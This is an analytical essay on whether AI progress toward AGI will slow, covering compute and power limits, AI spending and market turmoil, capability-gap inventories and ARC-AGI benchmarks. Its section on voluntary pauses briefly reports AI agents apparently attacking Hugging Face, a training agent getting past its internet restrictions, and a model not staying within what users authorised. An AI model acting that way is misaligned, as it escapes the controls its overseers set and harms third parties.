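Scaling laws describe how well a model predicts, not what it can do, and a small drop in prediction error can make a large difference to its abilities. Epoch AI observes that once a task starts to improve with scaling, it usually keeps improving predictably. For tasks that have not started to improve, scaling laws can't be used to predict progress.

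The usual reply to diminishing returns is that they apply to a fixed method, and developers keep changing methods. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, which makes each unit of compute nearly three times as useful every year. Reasoning models added a further gain in 2024. Developers had already tried letting models work longer on each answer, and reinforcement learning made the extra time far more productive. Epoch AI counts this as support for scaling, because the technique worked only once models were large enough and because more compute in reinforcement learning still gives better results. It also concedes that an algorithm can suddenly improve an ability that scaling had left weak, and that such advances are hard to predict.

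### Which input runs short first

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated the largest training run that each constraint on scaling would allow by the end of the decade. If training compute keeps growing on trend, a run in 2030 would use about 10,000 times as much as GPT-4, roughly the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

| Constraint | Largest feasible run in 2030, as a multiple of GPT-4 |
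|---|---|
| Electricity (data centres linked across the US) | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chip manufacturing | 5,000 to 300,000 |
| Data | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Delays inside the network of chips | 150,000 to 5 million |

Epoch AI found electricity to be the tightest constraint. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1 in 2024 on 16,000 chips, which required 27 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. If the trend continues, a 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much computation. Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient by then, a less precise number format to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so a 2030 run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts. The biggest aluminium smelters use about 1 gigawatt. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into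 Power Constraints by 2030* describes a later Epoch study, which projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, 2 million chips and 200 billion dollars, and again found power to be the most likely obstacle.

Both projections came before this year's shortages. Sterling (2026) reports in *Bubble or Boom?* that by early November 2026, finished AI hardware was sitting in warehouses for lack of electricity. Memory chips are scarce too. Alderson reports in *Is the AI compute crunch here?* that the price of one type of computer memory rose from 110 to 415 dollars between May and December 2025, and expects relief only when new factories open in large numbers in 2028. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to 56 billion dollars on expansion this year, and Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC's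 customers were still asking for more.

Customers compete with researchers for the same chips. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* estimates that about a third of AI's electricity went to serving users, a third to training and a third to experiments. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates that the world's capacity to produce AI output grows about 3.4-fold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. The demand figure rests on rough proxies, such as Google's traffic and the habits of the heaviest users at Apple and Meta, so the gap may be much smaller. If demand is growing that fast, companies will have to choose between using their chips for paying customers and using them for research.

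A data shortage looks less pressing than it did. Villalobos and colleagues, also at Epoch, forecast in 2022 that developers would exhaust the stock of high-quality text before 2026. Their 2024 revision of *Will we run out of data?* estimated that training sets would match the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. Epoch AI adds that images, audio and video could plausibly triple the supply. Reasoning training also needs much less human text, since the model trains on its own successful attempts. Data could still run short for work in which answers are hard to check.

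Researchers are the hardest input to increase. In *'We could hit a wall'*, published in the *Guardian* in January 2026, Milmo reported that Meta had offered OpenAI engineers signing-on bonuses of 100 million dollars. Such offers move people between companies but do not add to their number. If researchers remain scarce, AI agents will have to make up the shortfall.

### This decade or much later

These limits support an argument about timing that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made in *Situational Awareness* (2024). Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours and Dwarkesh Patel made versions of it in 2025. Compute has been able to grow several-fold a year because companies started from small budgets, found spare power and took chips from other uses, but each of these sources of growth runs out. If progress follows compute, and growth in compute has to slow around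 2030, then the chance of reaching AGI in a given year is high until about 2030 and much lower afterwards.

A calculation illustrates how much lower. Nobody knows how much more compute AGI would need, so the calculation assumes that each tenfold increase within some range is equally likely to be the one that is enough. It also assumes that compute grows fivefold a year from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030 and 1.5-fold a year after that. Four years of fast growth multiply compute by 625, which would take about 16 years at the slower rate. The three ranges below are illustrative assumptions.

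| Compute AGI needs, as a multiple of today's | Chance per year to 2030 | Chance by end of 2030 | Chance per year afterwards | Year the total reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10,000 | 17 points | 70% | 4 points | 2029 |
| 1 to 10 billion | 7 points | 28% | 2 points | 2043 |
| 1,000 to 10 billion | none | 0% | 2.5 points, from 2032 | 2052 |

An optimist who believes the top row has reason to hurry, because each year before 2030 is worth four later years. A sceptic who believes the bottom row accepts the same growth rates but expects the fast years to end before AGI arrives, leaving decades of slow progress. Patel combined the two views, thinking that AGI might come this decade but that otherwise the world could stay fairly normal into the 2030s or even the 2040s.

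The premise specifies when progress would slow, but not whether AGI would come before or after that point. The argument will alarm people who already think little is missing and reassure those who think much is.

Even with slower growth in compute, Epoch AI expects no "wall" in 2029, because chips become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year and companies can keep adding to their stock on a flat budget. Better algorithms would also soften the slowdown. If they triple the value of compute every year even as its growth slows, effective compute grows 15-fold a year before 2030 and 4.5-fold a year afterwards, so progress slows by a factor of about 1.8, compared with 4 from compute alone. But researchers need compute to test new algorithms, and Epoch AI cites some evidence that algorithmic progress depends on it, so both might slow together.

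The calculation applies least if AGI requires an idea that more compute would not reveal. The yearly chance of finding that idea would then depend on how many people are searching and how well, and 2030 would be a much less important date. Sarma and colleagues count compute trends, capital investment and scaling laws among the forecasting inputs with predictive value. These inputs are most useful for predicting near-term progress of the kind that compute has already produced.

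### Revenue against spending

Whether compute keeps growing even until 2030 depends on whether someone pays for it. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Sterling reports that four of them plan to spend 720 to 740 billion dollars this year, mostly on data centres and chips.

The two leading model developers together take in less than a fifth of the four companies' capital spending, based on press reports. Reuters, citing one source, reported in August that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than 65 billion dollars a year. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's near 70 billion in September.

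The comparison is too harsh, because buildings and chips last for several years and also support search, advertising and ordinary cloud services. If this year's purchases last five years on average, they cost about 146 billion dollars a year, which current revenue could nearly cover. But the companies plan to keep buying. After five years of spending at the same level, the yearly cost would reach the full 730 billion, before electricity and interest. Revenue would therefore have to keep growing fast to justify even flat spending.

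Revenue has been growing fast, with Anthropic's annual rate rising from 9 billion to 30 billion dollars in the first quarter of 2026. But The Business Times' *Nasdaq slides as Nvidia, OpenAI fuel fresh AI jitters on Wall Street* relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report on 4 December that OpenAI was behind its internal revenue targets for the fourth quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic are also under pressure from their commitments to future computing capacity, which the investor Steve Eisman estimates at about 2 trillion dollars in IBTimes UK's *Steve Eisman Warns AI Spending Could Fall 30% and Trigger a Massive*.

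Customers' returns are less impressive. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above 1 billion dollars were scaling up AI agents, against 27 per cent a year earlier, while the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. A firm can benefit from AI without earning higher profits, for instance when competition forces it to pass savings on to customers. Still, firms that see no gain after a few years can easily cut their AI spending.

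Investors and analysts disagree about whether AI spending can pay off without AGI. David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia wrote that nothing short of AGI would justify the investments proposed for the coming decade. The technology analyst Benedict Evans told Milmo that the spending was large but not impossible, since oil and gas extraction takes 600 billion dollars a year, and that generative AI could transform advertising, search and software without AGI. If Evans is right, a plateau need not bring a winter, whereas Cahn's view implies that even steady progress could bring one if it is too slow for lenders.

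### What could set off a winter

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, warned that AI could reach a technical plateau, though he considered this unlikely and expected progress to continue. "There is a clear possibility that we will hit a wall," he told Milmo, meaning an unforeseen difficulty without a quick solution. He thought a financial crash could follow, because many investors expect AI to keep advancing at its present pace.

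Higher borrowing costs troubled markets in 2026. Long-term US Treasury yields reached their highest level since 2002, and the Federal Reserve raised interest rates for the first time since 2023, according to Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026). Morgan Stanley had estimated that data centres would cost 2.9 trillion dollars by 2028, and that the big technology companies could cover only half from their own cash flow. The rest has to be borrowed, and some of the borrowers are financially fragile.

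CoreWeave, which borrows to buy chips and rents them to AI companies, is the most closely watched borrower. Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* reported that on 25 November CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 yielded almost 18 per cent, and the cost of insuring the debts of Oracle, Alphabet, SpaceX and CoreWeave against default reached records. At that rate, each billion dollars of new borrowing costs about 180 million a year in interest. CoreWeave has said that it will not sell ordinary bonds at such rates and will borrow against customers' contracts instead. Its difficulties affect the AI laboratories because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute.

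Public opposition to data centres became a financial matter in the same month. Their use of power and water, and their effect on household bills, were central issues in the US midterm elections. Burton (2026) reported in *AI bubble fears* that shares fell on fears of an AI slowdown when the Democrats won. Investing News Network judged that the result had raised the odds of rules that slow construction. Such rules could affect AI models without mentioning them, because a two-year delay in connecting a data centre postpones the revenue that was to repay its loans, and lenders who expect delays charge more or refuse to lend. Washington has also tightened export controls by requiring licences for advanced chips bound for Malaysia and four other countries.

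By late October, China's STAR 50 index of technology companies had fallen about 40 per cent from its midyear peak. In the week to 20 November, the S&P 500 fell into a correction (at least 10 per cent below its peak) and the Nasdaq-100 briefly entered a bear market (at least 20 per cent below). Turmoil over the leadership of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, added to the selling. After a rally on 23 November, American shares were still worth 5 trillion dollars less than at their peak (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *'Doesn't answer the big questions'*). On 4 December, Nvidia's shares fell another 7.8 per cent after a report that it would file its quarterly accounts late, and Oracle's fell to their lowest price in more than three years.

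None of this amounts to a winter yet. Even after the fall on 4 December, the main index of chip companies was up 32 per cent for the year and the S&P 500 almost 7 per cent, according to *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (The Business Times, 2026). The largest companies have so far raised their budgets. Doubts among customers and investors were also common in autumn 2025, when Goldman's *We're not in an 'AI winter'* (2025) described a possible "cold snap", but spending then rose steeply. One reason spending may hold up again, according to Lu Zhang of the investment firm Fusion Fund, is that big technology companies have to invest because they cannot risk letting a competitor control access to compute.

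Another AI winter would most likely start with loans becoming more expensive. That would slow data center construction and limit compute, so the next models would improve less, giving investors a new reason to leave. This could happen even if no key idea were missing, though outsiders would struggle to tell it apart from Bengio's wall.

### Slowing by choice

In 2026 the laboratories also slowed down on purpose. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models due for release, and a hold on its largest planned training run until 28 August. Both followed the discovery that the company's agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In August Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced that the company had stopped its external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning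 for several weeks. After a training agent got past its internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI halted training and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident of better safeguards.

OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what its users had authorised.

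These pauses are poor evidence that AI is running out of ideas. OpenAI withheld a model it had already built because of how the model behaved. Reliable obedience is arguably a missing ability, so in that sense the decision does reveal a gap. But the pause in training came from worry about what capable agents might do, not from stalled progress.

Voluntary slowing can still affect the inputs to AI progress. In September Dario Amodei called for a slower pace of development, and other industry leaders agreed. AI and chip shares then sold off worldwide, although chip shares recovered within about a week. Sam Altman later told *Fortune* that, given everything happening with safety, it would be unwise for OpenAI to go public now, which closes off one source of capital for now. A pause of a few weeks costs little, but a long industry-wide one would reduce revenue and give lenders another reason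 to be cautious.

Withholding models would also distort the measurements. Benchmarks and time horizons mostly cover models that companies release or let outsiders test, so a withheld model leaves the same flat stretch on a graph as a failed one. To tell the two apart, outsiders would need to know when companies finished training their models and how those models did on internal tests.

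## Inventories of the abilities still missing

Money and chips limit how long the present pace can last, but they don't show how far AI still has to go. Several research groups have tried to estimate that distance by listing the abilities that capable humans have and AI systems lack. One of these lists includes a score and is the basis for the most explicit argument that present systems are a single standard breakthrough away from AGI.

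### Ten abilities and a score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system that can match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, and his 32 co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus. Unlike Hassabis, they leave out physical skills.

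They took their list from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which they consider the best-validated model of human intelligence. The theory grew out of more than a century of factor analysis, in which psychologists give many people many tests and look for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people who are good at recalling digits are also good at recalling words, for example, the two tests probably draw on one ability. Most major intelligence tests given one-on-one are now organized around the theory.

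The list has ten abilities, each worth ten points, and 100 points means AGI.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say whether a sandwich takes longer to make than bread takes to bake | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in probability | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around fixed dates | 0 | 7 |
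| Working memory | Update a short list of numbers as instructed | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what a user said yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Say which flat shape cannot fold into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two invented words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quickly find the largest of several numbers | 3 | 3 |
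| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each ability divides into narrower ones with their own points. Long-term memory storage, for instance, has four points for linking new pieces of information, three for remembering the gist of stories and events, and three for exact recall. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so evaluators can use the best tests available or grade a system by hand. This makes the score harder to inflate by training on the test questions, but two graders may reach different totals, a drawback the researchers accept.

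A third of GPT-5's 30-point lead over GPT-4 comes from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero because it could not process images or sound. Developers can add those inputs only once. Another 13 points came from mathematics and reasoning. Speed and the two kinds of long-term memory did not improve.

### One breakthrough and much engineering

Adam Khoja, one of the 33 authors, then used the list to estimate how much was left. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) wrote *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* in response to Karpathy, who had just put AGI about a decade away. They set aside everything GPT-5 already did as well as people and estimated the size of advance needed for each remaining shortfall. The three sizes (business as usual, standard breakthrough and paradigm shift) come from their article.

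| Gap | Evidence in October 2025 | Advance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Visual reasoning | On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8%, GPT-5 70.8% and humans 88.9% | Business as usual |
| Spatial memory | On MindCube, GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 59.7%, still below humans | Business as usual |
| Hallucination | GPT-5 invented answers to more than 30% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts; Anthropic's models did so far less | Business as usual |
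| Reasoning about pictures | Models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when they received the puzzles as text | Business as usual, mainly better perception |
| Hearing and speech | A start-up's voice models outperformed those of the largest companies | Business as usual, given more priority |
| Speed | Cost and speed at a fixed level of performance improved every year | Business as usual |
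| World modelling | The best models were barely above chance at spotting physically impossible videos | Probably business as usual |
| Continual learning | GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero | Standard breakthrough |

For most rows, Khoja and Hiscott could point to rapidly rising scores or to another developer that was already ahead, which suggests that a method exists. They had neither kind of evidence for world modelling, but expected it to improve because general progress tends to lift many abilities at once. This is the argument from momentum again, applied to a single gap. LeCun and others think this gap may need a more fundamental advance.

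Continual learning had no trend. Khoja and Hiscott still expected it to need only an advance on the scale of OpenAI's first reasoning model, because the leading companies were working on it and Dario Amodei had described possible solutions close to existing methods.

GPT-5 was 43 points short of 100. On this account, 33 of those points need only ordinary research, and the other ten, for long-term memory storage, need a breakthrough. Khoja gave a 50 per cent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and 80 per cent by the end of 2030.

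His middle date is close to a straight-line projection. The total rose 30 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and at that rate it would reach 95 in about September 2028. But a system that is perfect at everything except storing new memories would score 90, so a score above 95 requires more than half of the memory points. The forecast therefore depends on when researchers solve memory storage, and the trend in the total can't be used to predict that because the memory storage score has not yet moved.

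### The list a year later

MindCube is the easiest item to check. A model sees a few pictures of a scene from different positions and must work out the parts it cannot see. *SATURN* (2026) describes the three kinds of question: piecing together a whole environment from successive partial views, working out how a scene looks from a new viewpoint, and placing objects that are partly hidden in four views taken at right angles. The full test has 21,154 questions, but researchers usually report results on a subset of 1,050, according to *From Views to Worlds* (2026). Epoch AI puts humans at about 95 per cent on a diagnostic subset.

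Scores rose by 1.4 points a month between GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and GPT-5, released in August 2025. At that pace, a model released three months after GPT-5 would score about 64 per cent. Google released Gemini 3 Pro that November, and *Spatial-TTT* (2026) reports that it scored 63.9 per cent. The measurements are not precise enough for so close a match to mean much. *ACE-Brain-0* (2026) gives GPT-4o 46.1 per cent, 7 points more than Khoja and Hiscott did, so a change in testing conditions can shift a score by more than the gain from GPT-5 to Gemini 3 Pro.

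Small models built for spatial tasks do much better. *Spatial-TTT* reports 76.2 per cent and *ACE-Brain-0* reports 82.1 per cent. These results support the business-as-usual label, since both models scored well above the leading general ones without a new paradigm. They are weaker evidence of progress toward AGI, which requires one system to have all the abilities. MindCube also comes with 10,000 training examples, so a model trained on them may partly be learning the format of the questions.

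SpatialViz-Bench, a test similar to SPACE, measures the ability to picture and manipulate shapes. *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, scored 50 per cent on a SpatialViz-Bench task. The best model in the original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025, had scored 36 per cent, and people score about 79 per cent. The gain between the two models is again about 1.4 points a month.

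If these rates held, general models would match people on both MindCube and the SpatialViz task in about September 2027, well before Khoja's middle date. But each projection rests on only two or three scores, and the last few points are often the slowest to gain. All the models are from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have come out since. On SPACE itself, the trend from GPT-4o to GPT-5 would reach the human average by about June 2026. Checking that would require testing a 2026 model on the same questions.

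The hallucination item would also need new scores, and SimpleQA results need careful reading because a model can do well partly by declining to answer when it is unsure. A model that declined every question would never invent a fact, so the rate of invented answers means little without the share of questions answered. In *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*, Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026) review methods that teach models to decline. They conclude that the skill transfers poorly between subjects and that training for it can make models refuse too often. This makes the business-as-usual label less secure than Khoja and Hiscott suggested when they inferred it from the better record of Anthropic's models.

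Progress on the spatial items thus roughly matched the prediction, at least through the end of 2025. Hassabis still listed continual learning, or learning from experience, among the missing abilities in April 2026.

### DeepMind's alternative

Google DeepMind published its own list in March 2026. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, object that earlier efforts, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, leave out parts of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. Their list also has ten entries, but they are different ones:

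- eight basic faculties: perception, generation (of text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and self-restraint;
- two that combine the others: problem solving and social cognition.

Mathematics and general knowledge, which together make up a fifth of the Hendrycks score, have no entries of their own. Speed is to be measured separately because it depends partly on hardware.

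Burnell and colleagues propose testing a system on private tasks that an independent body has checked, then giving the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The resulting profile shows what percentage of the sample the system beats on each of ten faculties. They do not combine these figures into a single score.

Their protocol has not yet produced a count of remaining gaps, because the paper profiles only imaginary systems. They also consider existing tests inadequate, since much of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition goes untested. Almost everyone who lists missing abilities suspects that AI lacks two of these, learning and metacognition.

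One example profile describes a system that beats the median person on all ten faculties. If the faculties were statistically independent, only one person in 1,024 (0.5¹⁰) would be above the median on every one. Human abilities correlate, so the true share is larger, but most people still fall below the median on at least one. Requiring above-median performance on every faculty is therefore a stricter test than "as capable as a typical adult".

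### How many gaps there are

Other authors list different numbers of gaps. Akinrele and colleagues, at the University of Alabama, reviewed research on agents and found 15 gaps in five groups: keeping track of a situation, pursuing goals, self-monitoring, interacting with an environment, and learning. Kriuk's self-published monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) lists seven problems that it says must be largely solved before anyone can credibly claim AGI. In *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) summarises its own report, which names eight limitations and is based largely on interviews.

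The five lists differ most in how finely they divide learning and memory.

| List | Number of entries | Entries that concern learning or remembering after release |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 10 | Long-term memory storage |
| Burnell and colleagues | 10 | Learning; memory |
| Akinrele and colleagues | 15 | Persistent memory; policy adaptation; continual learning; safe knowledge updates |
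| Kriuk | 7 | Continual learning; autonomous adaptation |
| AISI | 8 | Adaptability |

Akinrele and colleagues divide what Khoja and Hiscott treat as one breakthrough into four problems, each with its own research literature. Researchers working on persistent memory mostly build stores outside the model. Policy adaptation means adjusting how a system makes decisions when conditions change. Continual learning means adding skills without losing old ones. Safe knowledge updating means changing one fact without creating contradictions. For example, a system that learns that a company has moved its headquarters should also revise its beliefs about where the staff work. One discovery might solve all four problems or only one, and it is impossible to tell which from the lists.

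Kriuk goes furthest in the other direction, arguing that most of his seven problems are a single one, the inability to adapt without human help. He describes failure in unfamiliar situations as a failure to adapt to new data, and overconfidence as a failure to adapt confidence to competence. He concedes that combining familiar concepts in new ways and learning from few examples do not fit as neatly. But the same word can describe very different failures, and a method that prevents forgetting need not make a model better at judging its own certainty. Kriuk is also promoting a research programme built around adaptation, which gives him a reason to interpret other problems as failures to adapt.

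All five lists include learning after release and a system's ability to recognize what it does not know. The second gap appears under the labels hallucination, metacognition, self-monitoring, self-evaluation or reliability. The authors read much of the same research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent findings would be. They also disagree about how large the gaps are, since Khoja and Hiscott class hallucination as an ordinary engineering problem.

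The lists differ more on sustained work. AISI includes tasks that take people a long time, tasks whose results are hard to check, and work in messy settings. It cites an experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude model run a vending machine and the model failed to make a profit. Akinrele and colleagues list goal drift, an agent's gradual departure from its original objective. In the Hendrycks score, planning is worth one point in a hundred, and the sample task is a travel itinerary. No ability on that list requires sustaining a project for a month.

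Hendrycks and colleagues reply that their score measures mental abilities, not economically valuable work, and does not directly predict automation. This is consistent, but it means the score is a poor guide to the kind of AGI that OpenAI's charter describes.

Most of the experts AISI interviewed also saw AI's failure to produce original scientific insight as a major shortcoming. AISI proposed signs of progress, such as more AI-generated hypotheses surviving tests. It mainly chose experts who expected scaling to be enough for AGI, so scepticism about the technology cannot explain the length of its list. AISI concluded that every item on the list needed further advances.

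### Averages and weakest links

Adding up ten scores assumes that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues give a counterexample, a system that scores 90 in total but zero for long-term memory storage. They compare it to a person with amnesia and say the total could mislead, so they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores with the total.

Khoja's threshold of 95 rules out that case, but not others. Avoiding invented facts is worth only four points, and GPT-5 got none of them. A model with the same gap could still score 96, but it could not safely work unsupervised as a doctor or a lawyer.

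The score also depends on the weights. If long-term memory storage counted for nothing and the other nine abilities shared its points, GPT-5 would score 63. If it counted for 30 per cent, GPT-5 would score 44. Hendrycks and colleagues say that equal weights are one reasonable choice among several, and that they chose them to reward breadth.

Using the lowest score instead of the average would not solve the problem, because GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero despite the two and a half years of progress between them. The minimum shows whether a system has reached AGI on this definition, and the average gives some idea of how much work has been done, but neither shows how much is left. One missing ability worth ten points could take longer to develop than the other 33 missing points combined.

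### Whether tools count

Current AI systems often make up for a weak ability with a strong one, or with software. They keep notes in a large context window because they cannot store memories, and they search the web because they cannot reliably recall facts. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create a brittle illusion of generality. They argue that long context windows are expensive and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience.

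Burnell and colleagues are more accepting of tools. They judge what a system can accomplish, not how it does it, and they would test the model together with its built-in tools. They acknowledge that a model would then seem more intelligent whenever somebody improved its harness, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator. A history test would also measure web searching instead of memory if the system could look up the answers. As a partial remedy, they propose giving people the same tools.

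This disagreement can change the number of missing breakthroughs. If an agent with well-organised notes did a year's work as well as an employee who remembers it, the agent could count as having memory under the DeepMind approach, while Hendrycks and colleagues would still consider the ability missing. The same question has already come up on a smaller scale in spatial reasoning. *World2Mind* (2026) describes software that gives a model an account of a scene's layout that does not depend on the viewer's position. With it, GPT-5.2 improved by 19.5 per cent on MindCube's rotation questions. The remaining gap is smaller if the software counts as part of the system than if the model is tested alone.

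It probably makes sense to judge a workaround by how well it works as tasks get longer and less familiar. Notes that are good enough for an afternoon's work may be useless after six months, when the agent can no longer identify which ones matter.

### Giving human tests to machines

A short test can represent a broad ability in people because they perform consistently across related tasks. Someone who can solve a puzzle on a small grid can solve the same puzzle on a larger one, so an examiner need not test both. Khoja and Hiscott report that enlarging logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI test, without changing their logic, sharply lowered models' scores. They take this as a sign that the models have trouble seeing the puzzles rather than reasoning about them. The result also shows that passing one version of a task is weaker evidence of ability for a machine than for a person. Factor analysis identified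 the ten abilities from the way human scores vary together, and machine scores may not vary in the same way.

Hendrycks and colleagues test many narrow abilities separately and advise evaluators to rephrase questions or substitute similar ones. They treat success on any particular set of questions as necessary but usually not sufficient to show an ability. These precautions catch failures that examiners think to look for, but they help less with a skill so universal among people that no human test has ever included it.

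The inventories could also overstate the distance to AGI. Burnell and colleagues think it likely that some aspects of human cognition will prove irrelevant to machines, and they point out that AI systems have abilities people lack, such as reading text directly without seeing it. A system might therefore do everything a capable person can do and still fail a few human tests.

### Gaps nobody has listed

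An inventory can include only weaknesses that people have already noticed. People who built expert systems in the early 1980s would not have listed the cost of maintaining them, which became clear only after years of use. Today's agents have not yet been in use that long, so any weakness that appears only after long use is probably missing from all five lists.

Most of these researchers accept, to varying degrees, that their lists may be incomplete. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their account of intelligence is not exhaustive, and Burnell and colleagues call theirs a starting point that they expect to revise. AISI warns that unforeseen bottlenecks may emerge. Kriuk objects more generally that a list of capabilities is never complete. Khoja and Hiscott, by contrast, conclude that AGI is "a standard breakthrough and business-as-usual research away". That follows for AGI as their list defines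 it, but it follows for AI that can match a capable human across the whole range of cognitive tasks only if the list omits nothing important, since a missing ability could require an advance of any size.

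## Experiments designed to expose a missing ability

Claiming that AI lacks an ability is easier than showing it. Showing it requires a test that systems without the ability will fail, and building one commits the researcher to a prediction. François Chollet, researchers at Meta who shared LeCun's interest in the physical world, and a group at Apple all built such tests. AI systems have since passed some of them.

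### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that AI researchers were wrong to measure intelligence by skill at a task, because skill can come from enormous amounts of practice or from knowledge that programmers put in. A Go program that beats every human after millions of games is very skilled, but a person who plays decently after a week has learned far more from each game. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he later co-founded, still works from this idea in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

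He published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, with the 2019 paper. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The rule might be to colour in every closed outline. The puzzles require only basic notions such as objects, symmetry, and inside and outside. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers are useless, and it provides too few examples for ordinary statistical learning.

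The winning program in the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles by brute force, trying combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. The best contest score reached 30 per cent in 2023, according to ARC Prize, and 53.5 per cent in 2024. The 2024 gain came from test-time training, which adjusts a model's parameters on a puzzle's examples before the model answers. Language models grew enormously over these years but still did badly until late 2024, when OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and especially o3, did better.

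Chollet was right about pretraining, since more than six years of larger runs did not supply the missing ability. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, even the newest language models still performed poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026 if they could not reason before answering. But the reasoning models that did acquire the ability were built on top of those same language models, so it required adding to the existing method rather than replacing it.

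| Version | Released | Task | Early best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Infer one rule from a few grids | 20% (2020 contest) | Over 90% (GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Combine several rules | 24% (2025 contest) | 91% (2026 contest) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Learn a game without instructions | About 0.5% (March 2026) | 81% (Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026, standard harness) |

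ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids but made the rules deeper, so people needed about five minutes per puzzle instead of 30 seconds. *OpenAI GPT-5.6* (Alberto) gives the July figure in the table and reports that the model scored above 90 per cent on both older versions. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the December results. The winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, confirms the contest score and adds that the system ran without internet access.

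The foundation suspects that developers' models reached high scores on the first two versions partly through practice. Because a program can check an answer to one of these puzzles, a developer can have a model invent and solve millions of them, then train it on the correct solutions. The private puzzles are then largely familiar to the model. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's written reasoning used the correct ARC colour for each number code, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. This shows that the model's training included the format, but not how much practice the model had or how much of its score came from that practice.

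### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player has at most five keys, an undo key and the ability to click on a cell, and nobody explains what the controls do or what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones require the player to combine what they learned in the earlier ones. Most people finish a game in a few minutes.

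The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols, and checked that the games differed from one another. They treated two games as probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half the combined length of two separate solutions.

For each level, the score compares the number of actions a person needed, *h*, with the number the AI needed, *a*:

score = (*h* / *a*)², up to a maximum of 1

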